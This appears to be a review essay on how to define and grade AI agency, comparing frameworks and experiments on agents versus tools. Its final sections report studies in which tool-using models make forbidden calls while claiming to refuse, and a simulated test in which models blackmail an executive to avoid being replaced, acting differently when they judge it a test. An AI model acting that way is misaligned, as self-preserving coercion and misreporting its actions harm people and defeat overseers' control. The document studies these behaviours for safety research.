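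- **A boundary.** A person using a stick might count as one system or as a person and a stick. The boundary around an AI system might take in the whole neural network or only its last few layers.
- **Being the source of its actions.** Whether a system is the source depends on which causal variables the observer includes, as it does for Kenton and colleagues.
- **A goal.** Any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees might "want" 20 degrees, and a rock might want to roll downhill. An observer needs some further principle to dismiss such goals as meaningless.
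- **Adapting.** A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs adapts if any change of output counts. It doesn't if only a change of rule counts.

The last of these matters for language models. Suppose researchers swap two commands in the unattended set-up, and the system detects the odd results and starts using each command in place of the other. If the researchers treat the weights as one fixed rule for turning text into commands, the system has not adapted, but if they compare its behaviour before and after it detected the swap, it has adapted and might pass Kenton's test.

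Abel and colleagues give a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition of a frame, and a proof, to later work. Their argument shows that reasonable frames can give different results for many systems, but it doesn't show this for every system, so a payroll program might fail the test for agency, and the unattended set-up might pass it, in any frame an evaluator would seriously consider. Barandiaran and colleagues would probably also reject the treatment of boundaries, since on their account an agent draws its own boundary. That reply helps with bacteria, but with software somebody has to decide whether the scaffold is part of the system.

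Even if the argument succeeds, it rules out only a line without a stated frame. Speed also depends on a frame, but speed limits work because everyone knows they mean speed relative to the road. An evaluator could likewise state that the system includes the model and its scaffold but not the person who approves its actions, that the candidate goal is the task in the prompt, and that a change of behaviour within a run counts as adapting. Two evaluators who use this frame will agree on what they are testing, even if they disagree about the evidence. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes a similar point about goals, that a measure relative to a list of candidate goals makes a hidden interpretation explicit.

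There is no known way to convert a score for agency from one frame to another, as physicists can with speed, so results from different frames may not be comparable. There is also no frame that everyone already uses, like the road when measuring a car's speed. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) holds that there are generally many ways to interpret a given system as an agent, and Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose between frames. A developer that wanted to avoid having its system labelled an agent could count users' approvals as part of the system's surroundings in one test and part of the system in another. For a rule with consequences, someone other than the developer would have to fix the frame in advance.

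### From a score to a yes or no

Stating the frame doesn't produce a line by itself, because most of these tests give a number.

| Test | Result | What a yes-or-no answer still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | A probability from 0 to 1 | A cut-off, and agreed starting probabilities |
| Kenton and colleagues | A label for each variable | In practice, a rule for when a change in behaviour is large enough to count |
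| MacDermott and colleagues | A score from 0 up to a limit set by the task | A cut-off that allows for the size of the task |
| Everitt and colleagues | A score, with 0 for chance and 1 for full use of abilities | A cut-off, and a separate reason to think it marks agency |
| Arghal and colleagues | Several measures of behaviour and internal activity | A way to combine them, and a cut-off |

Orseau's method and MEG produce different kinds of numbers. A probability of 0.8 from Orseau's method means that the observer is fairly confident the system is an agent, not that it has 80% of full agency. A thermostat can stay near 0.5 however long it is observed, because it is explained equally well as an agent or as a non-agent. MEG measures a degree of agency, but its maximum rises with the number of decisions. The maximum is 0.69 for one choice between left and right, and 6.9 for ten such choices.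 A single cut-off for all tasks would therefore make systems look more like agents just because their tasks were longer.

Everitt's score doesn't separate agents from tools, even though it has a natural maximum. A payroll program that always calculates wages as well as it can would score 1, higher than most of the language models did. Everitt and colleagues didn't intend the score as a test of which systems are agents, and they wonder whether language models are best understood as agents.

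Kenton's test comes closest to a sharp line, since in theory any change of policy counts. In practice, though, researchers see a limited number of trials. If a mouse went left in 50 trials out of 100 before the cheese moved and in 56 afterwards, they would have to decide whether its policy had changed or the difference was chance. To apply the test, researchers therefore need a cut-off for the evidence.

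Other recent work doesn't remove the need for a cut-off. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that behaviour is inadequate evidence of agency because outside factors can stop a system from acting as it otherwise could. It proposes only a necessary condition, which could at most show that a system is not an agent. *Math for AI safety* says that agency comes in degrees and that goals and beliefs still lack precise definitions. Until then, it suggests using a system's time horizon, the most difficult task at which it succeeds about half the time. This measure doesn't require a theory of goals, but the success rate of about half is also a cut-off.

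*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) assesses how far a system behaves as if it had intentions, using criteria from law and philosophy such as purpose, foresight and coherence. It converts the assessment into levels, so the cut-offs are part of the result. For purpose, the scale runs from 0, for a system that only reacts, to 4, for one that sustains its own goals in different contexts. According to *Defining AI Agents*, the levels are meant as thresholds for managing risk. An organisation could require more oversight at level 3 than at level 2, but it would need evidence about what systems at those levels do to justify the extra oversight.

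## Levels and profiles of agency

Several researchers describe how much agency a system has, usually on more than one scale, instead of asking whether it is an agent. A score for agency needs a cut-off only if someone wants a yes-or-no answer from it. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) lists four characteristics that tend to increase agency, especially in combination: underspecification (the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do it), directness of impact (its actions affect the world without a person mediating them), goal-directedness, and long-term planning.

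One example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, reads the papers, follows up the references and writes the text. A more agentic system would need only the topic. The person would have less to do but would also lose the chance to judge which papers are relevant.

Chan and colleagues wanted to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do. This required showing that control falls as agency rises, not finding the point where agency begins. They still say that factory robots "are autonomous but do not have agency", because the robots affect only the product they are making. If agency comes in degrees, one would expect the robots to have a little. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) uses the word "agent" only for systems with "relatively high degrees of agency", but does not specify how high.

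Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper from OpenAI, say there is "no clear line" between agents and systems like GPT-4. They speak instead of a system's "agenticness", which has four components: the complexity of its goals, the complexity of its environment, its ability to adapt to the unexpected, and how far it can work without supervision. On their account, a system that answers analytical questions about law and programming has more complex goals than one that only sorts texts into those two subjects. Neither system acts on the world, so both would score low for directness of impact on Chan's list. Graded accounts can therefore differ on how much a difference between systems matters, just as definitions can differ on which systems are agents.

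### Four dimensions and four profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) give the most detailed account in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. They compared seven definitions from computer science and arrived at four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Each has levels from 0 to 5. The table gives three of them in shortened form. The "principal" is whoever directs the system, usually a person.

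| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | No goal | Cannot do a task in any domain |
| 1 | Does one automated task; the principal directly oversees the rest | Pursues one goal fairly directly | Masters one task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks; the principal must be ready to take over | Pursues one goal through a more complex sequence of actions | Masters closely related tasks, such as board games |
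| 3 | Does most tasks; needs the principal's input on critical decisions | Breaks a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Works across domains that need different abilities |
| 4 | Does all tasks in certain circumstances; the principal oversees the rest | Balances and sequences many subgoals, some of them hard | Covers most human cognitive domains |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight | Also generates its own goals and interprets vague ones | Covers all human cognitive tasks |

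Efficacy, the power to affect an environment, depends on how much the system can change and on what kind of environment it works in.

| What the system can change | Simulated environment | Environment it reaches through people | Physical environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, it only observes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A little | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A substantial amount | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Nearly everything | 3 | 4 | 5 |

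Kasirzadeh and Gabriel illustrate high efficacy with a financial system that executes trades worth millions by itself, but this system fits none of the environments in their grid. The trades are not simulated, no person carries them out, and the system does not handle the "tangible objects" that define a physical environment. The unattended coding set-up does not fit either when it deletes a customer database. They present the grid as initial guidance and suggest that considering speed, scale and reversibility could improve it.

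A system's levels on the four dimensions make up its agentic profile. They give four examples:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo chooses its moves without help but can affect nothing outside a game of Go. ChatGPT-3.5 can discuss almost anything, but it affects the world only through what its readers do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could carry out longer sequences of actions and operate a computer. The Waymo car has the highest autonomy and efficacy of the four, since it moves through real traffic with only occasional remote help, but its only task is driving.

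Some of these ratings are debatable. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 level 3 for goal complexity, which requires breaking a goal into subgoals, but they also say it lacks the reasoning to do this for sufficiently complex goals. They concede that nobody has yet validated a measure for each dimension, so the ratings are informed judgements.

A system's profile can change when it gains tools, memory or a few hundred million users, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest reassessing profiles regularly for each deployment. The four set-ups of one language model would each need their own profile.

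### The levels of driving automation

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their autonomy scale from the one that engineers use for cars. SAE International, a standards body, first published it in 2014. The current edition is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which has six levels:

- Level 0: the driver does all the driving.
- Level 1: the system handles either steering or speed.
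- Level 2: it handles both, while the driver watches the road.
- Level 3: it does all the driving in certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when it requests this.
- Level 4: it does all the driving in certain conditions, and nobody needs to be ready.
- Level 5: it does all the driving wherever a human could.

A driving automation feature's SAE level depends on the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the system monitors the road and whether it can bring the car to safety by itself after a failure. SAE calls the levels "discrete and mutually exclusive". The scale therefore has sharp boundaries between ordered levels, even though people often cite it as the model for a graded approach.

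SAE hopes its levels of driving automation will help lawmakers decide what a regulation covers, but it describes them as technical rather than legal. A legislature that attaches duties to Level 3 would therefore need its own reason for starting at that level.

The manufacturer determines the level of driving automation based on the role that the design and instructions give the user, so observing the car isn't enough to identify the level. A driver who stops watching the road while a Level 1 feature is on still has the role of driver. A similar rule for AI agents would classify a coding system as supervised because its manual tells users to read every command, even if most click "approve" without reading.

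In the standard, a level belongs to whichever feature is switched on, and one car can have features at several levels, though people also talk about "a Level 4 car". The boundaries were not clear from the start. The main change in the 2021 revision was to clarify the difference between Levels 3 and 4, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a report on the standard's first ten years, views such changes favourably. It describes the levels as starting out as shared vocabulary for engineers and later expanding to cover the human roles in automated driving.

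Engineers had an advantage because driving is a single task with well-known parts. An AI agent might book a flight and then rewrite a program, and no agreed list of subtasks covers both.

### Levels set by the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* needs no such list because it classifies what the user does. Feng, McDonald and Zhang imagine a user who wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and they keep the model, tools and computer the same at every level.

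| Level | User's role | How the work gets done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and leads the research; the agent suggests searches and summarises reports on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | They share a plan and divide the tasks; the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and consults the user about direction and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants consent for a consequential step |
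| 5 | Observer | The agent writes the whole report; the user can read its logs or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user. They distinguish this from agency, the capacity to form and carry out intentions, which they think grows with the tools available. An agent that can only call a calculator has little agency, but a lot of autonomy if it runs all day in the background. An agent with many tools that keeps checking with its user has more agency and less autonomy. The distinction is useful because developers can make a system safer in two ways, by removing some of its tools or by making it check with someone more often.

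*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) develops the idea into five-level scales for autonomy and agency, and puts reversibility on the agency scale. Reversibility depends on the action itself, while approval requirements are part of the autonomy design. For example, deleting the only backup is irreversible even if a person approves it.

The role names can easily mislead. In the approval set-up, a person approves every step, which is a level 1 rule even though it sounds like level 4. A level 4 agent asks only about exceptional steps. The system in the approval set-up may also draw up its own plan, as at level 3.

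Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate, with renewal whenever its tools or environment change. To find the level, an evaluator would first run the agent without help and then add user involvement until its success rate reached a threshold, T. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks alone and on 85% with simple approvals would be level 5 if T were 65% and level 4 if T were 80%.

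This test also seems to make the level depend on capability again. An agent built to run alone, but that usually fails, would get a low level because it would need a lot of help to reach T, even though nobody would give it that help in use. An evaluator worried about accidents would want to know both that the agent runs without help and that it usually fails, and could learn neither from the level alone.

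The same level number can also mean different things on different scales. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) studied agents that sent email, ran commands and managed files without supervision, and placed them at level 2 of Mirsky's six-level scale. To reach level 3, the agents would have had to recognise when a task was beyond them and hand control to a person. An agent can therefore move up Mirsky's scale by learning when to ask for help, although asking for more help usually moves it down Feng's.

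### What the benchmarks cover

Better measurements might settle some of these disputes. *Defining AI Agents*, the compendium by Lassiter and Bent, sorts existing benchmarks and metrics under five components of agency: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence (staying consistent over time). Bent had earlier proposed these components as scales for grading any system that passes a minimum test.

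Environmental interaction has plenty of measures, particularly for tool use and for resistance to faults and attacks. Even here, somebody has to choose weights. One index gives an agent 1 point for using the best tool, −0.5 for overlooking a better one and −1 for misusing a tool, then divides by the number of opportunities. Take two agents with 20 opportunities each. One uses the best tool 15 times and misuses a tool 5 times. The other uses the best tool 14 times, overlooks a better one 4 times and misuses one twice:

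Agent A: (15 − 5) / 20 = 0.5
Agent B: (14 − 2 − 2) / 20 = 0.5

They tie, but an evaluator concerned about damage would probably prefer the agent with fewer misuses.

Researchers have proposed several sets of levels for autonomy but few direct measures of it. One set, by Morris and colleagues, runs from "AI as a tool" to "AI as an agent", which turns the disputed distinction into two ends of a scale. Most of the formulas that the compendium lists under autonomy measure safety, such as how often an agent breaks a policy. The rate at which supervisors intervene is closer to a direct measure of autonomy, but it also depends on the supervisors and falls to zero if they stop paying attention.

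Temporal coherence has the weakest basis, because all its formulas come from one 2026 paper. They measure how far a system's internal state has moved from a reference state. Lassiter and Bent call for proper benchmarks of memory and of whether a system keeps track of its situation. They also point out that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade generality by how many tasks a system has mastered without defining mastery. A definition might combine accuracy with how often the system achieves it, as researchers who study human learning do. There is also no navigation measure that works for all models, and no way to track spatial errors such as descriptions of impossible layouts.

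### Adding up the scores

Even perfect measurements on each dimension would not show which of two systems has more agency overall. In an invented example, evaluators score a trading system and a supervised general assistant from 0 to 1 on each dimension.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading system | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Supervised assistant | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

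With equal weights of 0.25, the assistant has more agency:

Trading system: 0.25 × (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.525
Assistant: 0.25 × (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.9) = 0.60

Now give autonomy and efficacy weights of 0.4 each, and the other two 0.1 each:

Trading system: 0.36 + 0.32 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.72
Assistant: 0.12 + 0.20 + 0.07 + 0.09 = 0.48

The new weights reverse the order. If the weights stay equal within each pair, the order reverses once autonomy and efficacy together carry more than about 57% of the total weight. If any system scoring above 0.55 counted as an agent, only the assistant would qualify under the original weights and only the trading system under the new ones.

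Both sets of weights are reasonable. Someone worried about sudden losses while nobody is watching has reason to emphasise autonomy and efficacy, while someone worried about people using a system in ways its developer never tested has reason to emphasise generality. Lists of criteria for science have the same problem, since people can reasonably weight the criteria differently.

Averaging also lets a high score make up for a low one, as it did for string theory. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reject this at the bottom of their scales, saying that something with no goal, or no ability to influence an environment, is not an agent. Their levels are also only ranked, and nothing shows that the step from 1 to 2 is as big as the step from 4 to 5, so averages of them have no clear meaning.

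Some of the four systems can be ranked without choosing weights for the dimensions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools scores at least as high as ChatGPT-3.5 on all four dimensions and higher on three, so it has more agency under any positive weights. By the same reasoning, Claude and the Waymo car both have more agency than AlphaGo. In the remaining three of the six pairs, including Claude and Waymo, each system scores higher than the other on at least one dimension.

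### More lines with less at stake

Dividing agency into levels adds sharp lines. A definition of an agent has one boundary, while four dimensions with six levels each have 20 boundaries and 1,296 possible profiles. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) has even more dimensions, seven in total, each with three subdimensions. The number of levels is partly a matter of convenience. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a large company's framework, uses five levels of allowed autonomy because they were workable in the company's reviews, and says that other organisations may want a different number. The line between agents and tools also reappears in the framework's separate capability scale, where systems at level 2 "may qualify" as agents and those at level 3 are "unequivocally" agents.

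Having more levels need not cause more disputes, because each boundary can matter less. If monitoring gets slightly stricter at every level, a system placed one level too low gets slightly less monitoring than it should. But if all the safeguards start at level 3, the boundary below it has the same effect as a line between agents and tools, and people will argue about it just as hard. Feng and colleagues also warn against reading too much into a difference of one level. A level 5 agent that can earn money on its own may look more dangerous than a level 4 agent that can't, but the risks are similar if the level 4 agent needs only one simple approval to do the same.

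A profile can also supply a yes-or-no answer when one is needed. To document the most important agents on the market without choosing between definitions, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) turned graded properties into entry requirements for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. Products had to meet all of them: at least intermediate autonomy, at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, the ability to write to a computer as well as read from it, and the ability to handle vague instructions and new tasks. Together with requirements for impact and availability, these reduced 95 candidates to 30 products. The search set-up would be excluded because it lacks write access, which is reasonable for a catalogue but would be a poor reason to skip a prompt injection test.

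Applying Feng's levels to the 30 products was harder. Browser agents were mostly at levels 4 and 5, but ChatGPT Agent ranged from 2 to 4, and HubSpot's agents were at levels 1–3 while a customer designed them and level 5 once they ran on automatic triggers. Staufer and colleagues also equated Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's intermediate autonomy with Feng's level 2. Intermediate autonomy looks at least as close to level 3, where the agent does the work and consults the user, and the choice between the two levels could determine whether a product near the threshold is included.

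Many decisions do not require combining the dimensions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel link each one to a different safeguard. Autonomy determines how closely to monitor a system, and efficacy how much protection to put around it. Goal complexity affects how to check alignment, since comparing outputs with human examples works for a summariser but not for a system with long plans. Generality indicates whether rules for one industry are enough. On this approach, the trading system would get constant monitoring, an override and limits on its trades, while the assistant would get alignment tests in many different domains. Researchers can also use profiles to study one dimension at a time. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) varied autonomy and held efficacy, generality and goal complexity fixed, so its results concern autonomy rather than agency in general.

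Some safeguards do depend on a combination of dimensions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think full autonomy is undesirable unless, among other things, the system's efficacy is wholly contained. A rule could therefore require continuous monitoring for any system that is both at autonomy level 4 or above and at efficacy level 3 or above. Such a rule needs two cut-offs but no weights, and anyone who disagrees with it can see which cut-off to dispute.

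Profiles help least when an evaluator has to make a single overall decision. An evaluator who has time to test only the trading system or the assistant cannot tell from the table of scores which one to test. That depends on which system is more likely to misbehave and how much harm that would do, which the evaluator can learn only from how such systems behave.

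## Whether agents and tools behave differently under test

People argued that AI would be safer if it only gave advice long before language models could run commands. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of very intelligent machines. One of his objections, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute neglected the distinction between "tool" and "agent" AI. If he was right, developers could avoid much of the danger by building tools instead of agents. Researchers can now test this, at least in part, by giving one model the same request in conversation and with tools.

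### Advice instead of action

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and shows the driver the best one. The driver can ignore the suggestion, and the program has no goal that tricking anyone would serve. In a passage quoted in Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Karnofsky says that tools and agents both start by calculating which action would score best on some measure, such as journey time. A tool then displays the result for the user to consider, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the calculation from the step that follows it in most or all modern software, and expected the same of a very advanced AI.

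Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied that the display step hides much of the difficulty. Suppose an AI recommends a DNA sequence that it predicts will produce a cure for cancer. People can't confirm how the protein will fold, so whoever approves the plan must take it on trust. Programmers could make the AI prefer plans that people find understandable, but it would then choose its explanations for their effect on the user, which brings back the risk of manipulation. Yudkowsky also thought that an adviser would need much the same parts as an agent, including a model of the world and a way to search for plans. He accepted that advisers might be the best solution but didn't think they were an obvious one.

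Gwern's objection is that tools won't stay tools. Part of the argument is economic, because a person who checks every step limits how much a faster machine can help. In an invented example, a model takes nine minutes to write a change to a program and its user takes one minute to approve it. The model then becomes ten times faster:

Before: 9 + 1 = 10 minutes, of which the user takes 10%
After: 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 minutes, of which the user takes 53%

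As models have become faster, waiting for the user's approval has gone from a minor delay to the main one, so users are increasingly tempted to turn off approvals. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than beginners, which fits this explanation, although the finding doesn't compare faster and slower models.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, since they can choose what to read, which experiments to run and how long to think. Gwern reasons that an agent can always decline to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool. This argument is weaker than it seems because an agent first has to learn when not to act, as Gwern acknowledges, and doing well at a task is different from being safe. The economic argument is stronger, and it poses a problem for evaluators because a system they tested as a tool may be working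 as an agent a year later.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions the assumption both sides started from. Researchers studying very advanced AI usually imagined a single mind pursuing goals, an idea borrowed from idealised models of human decision-makers. Drexler instead expected a large collection of services, each doing a limited job, with some of them developing new services. One service might design a bridge and another check the design, without either having the goal of building bridges. Today's products only partly fit this description, because companies sell AI as a service but a single general model often does the designing, checking and ordering of materials.

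### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a detailed design for a powerful AI that isn't an agent, which they call a "Scientist AI". It would form theories that explain its data and use them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. People could use it for research or as a guardrail that checks the actions an agent proposes. Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's intelligence, its goal-directedness and the range of actions open to it. They also concede that someone could turn their predictor into an agent by asking it what to do to reach some goal, doing it, and feeding back what happened, which is the same loop that a scaffold runs.

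*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) attributes the danger to training. Models that learn to imitate people may pick up human drives, and models rewarded for pleasing people may learn to steer people. On this view, a chatbot that flatters its users already has part of the problem, even if it has no tools.

Their design tries to remove both causes. Its training data would mostly record that somebody claimed something, not that the claim is true, so that the predictor treats a statement of a goal as evidence about the speaker. Training would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. A guardrail would then compare the predicted chance of harm with and without each answer:

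Δ = logit(chance of harm with the answer) − logit(chance of harm without it)
logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The system withholds an answer if Δ reaches a set threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1. An answer that raises the chance of harm from 1% to 3% has Δ = −3.48 − (−4.60) = 1.12, so the system withholds it. An answer that raises the chance from 50% to 52% has Δ = 0.08, so the system releases it, although it adds the same two percentage points. Whoever sets the threshold is therefore deciding how much added risk to tolerate in situations that are already dangerous.

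Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm despite this guardrail. To do so, the predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in training rewards that pattern. The proof does not cover ordinary mistakes or deliberate misuse. The process for labelling the training data exists only as a list of requirements, and the condition on training is hard to check from a finished system's behaviour. The guarantee also covers only the predictor, which could still be part of an agent. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to build the system, plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Until then, the evidence has to come from ordinary language models, with and without tools.

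### The same request in chat and with tools

The most informative experiment moved from chat to tool use in steps. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight models with public weights harmful requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs each request with tools for carrying it out. The first condition was ordinary chat, and the second added instructions written for an agent but no tools. In another, the models could see the tools but were told to answer in words. In the last, they were told to use the tools. The table gives refusal rates for five of the models.

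| Model | Chat | Agent instructions, no tools | Tools visible, answer in words | Tools visible, use them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 39.5 | 9.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 64.2 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 73.0 | 29.5 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 85.0 | 78.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 98.1 | 82.6 | 79.4 |

Without tools, agent instructions made little difference to how often models refused. The average refusal rate across all eight models was 92% in chat, 94% with agent instructions, 69% with visible tools, and 53% with an instruction to use them. An evaluator who tested only in chat would have thought most of these models were about equally safe. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B refused almost the same share of requests in chat, but with tools one refused a tenth of them and the other more than three quarters.

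The models could still recognise harm when using tools, since Rodríguez and colleagues could tell harmful requests from harmless ones by reading the models' internal activity. But a request had to look considerably more harmful for a model to refuse it with tools than without them. The gap was largest for the requests that looked least harmful.

Some of the difference may come from the measurement. In chat, another model judged whether an answer was a refusal, but with tools the researchers checked for particular tool calls. They also had to change the wording of the instructions between conditions. They turned off the models' extended reasoning where they could, so the results may not carry over to systems that reason at length before they act.

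In *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026), Pan, Yang and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of requests as a chatbot and 3% of the same requests as an agent. To look for the cause, they added the parts of an agent's input one at a time and measured how well the model's internal refusal signal separated harmful requests from harmless ones. The score is the chance that a harmful request produces a stronger signal than a harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

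| Input to Llama-3.1-8B | Score |
|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 |
| With a description of the agent's role | 0.933 |
| With instructions for using tools as well | 0.891 |
| With the list of tools as well | 0.740 |
| The same, with the tools described in plain text | 0.885 |
| The same, with the usual format but meaningless words | 0.776 |

Most of the loss came from the structured format developers use to describe tools to a model. Plain descriptions of the same tools restored most of the signal, while nonsense in the usual format restored little. Two other small models showed the same pattern. Pan and colleagues think training may have taught models to associate this format with carrying out instructions. They built a safeguard that first assesses each request using plain descriptions. It raised the average refusal rate across four models from 23.8% to 70.6%.

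If this is right, much of the gap between chat and tool use has little to do with autonomy or goals, and a developer could narrow it without making the system less of an agent. But the internal scores do not show how much of the change in behaviour is due to the format, and a larger model may be less sensitive to format.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, looked at what happened to requests that a model had already refused in chat. They wrote matching versions for finance, healthcare, education and law, and defined 20 forbidden actions that a program could detect. Their main measure is:

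Divergence = refused in chat but unsafe with tools / all refused in chat

Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat. When given tools, it made an unsafe call for about 150 of the requests it had refused, a divergence of 0.52 (150 / 289). The other four models scored between 0.10 and 0.29. The measure counts only requests that the model refused in chat, so a model can't raise its score just by refusing little there.

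A model can lower its divergence score by doing little, though. Command R, which had the lowest divergence, made a tool call for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. The versions with tools also named the tools to use, so they differed from the chat versions in more than one way. A second chat version with different wording would have shown how often a model reverses its refusals for reasons unrelated to tools. Gupta and colleagues use "agent" for any model with a set of tools, without planning or memory, so their results concern systems much closer to the search set-up than to one that works unattended all day.

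### Refusing in words while acting

A model with tools can also refuse and comply in the same run. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six frontier models of February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in simulated workplaces with confidential records. Most of the prompts were adversarial. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its final answer in 266 runs, but in 211 of those (79%) it had also attempted a forbidden call. For Claude, the share was about 7%. Even with explicit safety instructions, the six models together produced 219 contradictory runs.

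Some of these runs may be less alarming than they seem. The researchers scored the text after all the tool calls had finished, and in most domains any call to a tool that read sensitive data was forbidden. A model could therefore open a record, see that it was confidential and decline to pass it on. That is still a privacy breach, but it differs from promising not to do something while doing it. Cartagena and Teixeira point out that three quarters of the 219 runs contained only one forbidden call, which makes extensive exploration unlikely but doesn't rule out a single exploratory call.

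With neutral instructions, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21–33% for the other models, but it made no tool call at all in 74% of its runs. In runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11–24% of the time. If a score counts only harmful actions, an inactive system can score as well as a cautious one, so an evaluator also needs to test whether the system does harmless tasks. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often when software blocked those calls as when it didn't, although blocking reduced how much private data reached the final answer.

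### Differences among agents

A system's behaviour can change as much while it remains an agent as when it is first given tools. In Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment, which kept the tools and weights the same throughout, GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 16% of runs when the instructions encouraged tool use, 31% when they were neutral and 73% when they stressed safety. DeepSeek V3.2 unexpectedly avoided more forbidden calls when told to use tools freely, mainly because it then made fewer calls of any kind.

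An agent's behavior can also depend on where information about a danger appears. *SEAM* (2026) tested computer-use agents, which read a screen and operate the controls. The signs of danger were spread across several screens, and agents often carried out the harmful action. Adding one sentence to the user's instruction that stated the hazard, with the screens unchanged, reduced harmful actions to between 1.1% and 22.0% for every general-purpose model. The agents apparently knew enough to avoid the harm but didn't put the clues together. Proprietary models rarely caused the harm with or without the added sentence, but they also left much of the harmless work undone.

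Refusal rates in chat also depend on the test. In chat, Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of harmful requests in Rodríguez's experiment and 58% in Pan's, because the two groups used different requests and instructions. That 36-point gap is larger than the difference between chat and tool use for five of Rodríguez's eight models.

The set-up also affects capability scores. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles in which an AI has to work out the rules by acting. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, November 2026). Both runs were agentic, so the label "agent" gave no reason to expect a difference of nearly 30 points.

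### Blackmail at a fictional company

The best-known evidence that agents can act against their users comes from a test with no chat condition for comparison. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of a simulated email account at a fictional company. In the main scenario, a model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

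Anthropic had written the scenario so that blackmail was an obvious way to prevent the replacement and other ways were unlikely to work. The company said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. The models may also have noticed how convenient the emails were. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, the model blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded it was a test. The model may behave worse when it thinks the stakes are real, or the runs in which it failed to spot the test may have differed in other ways.

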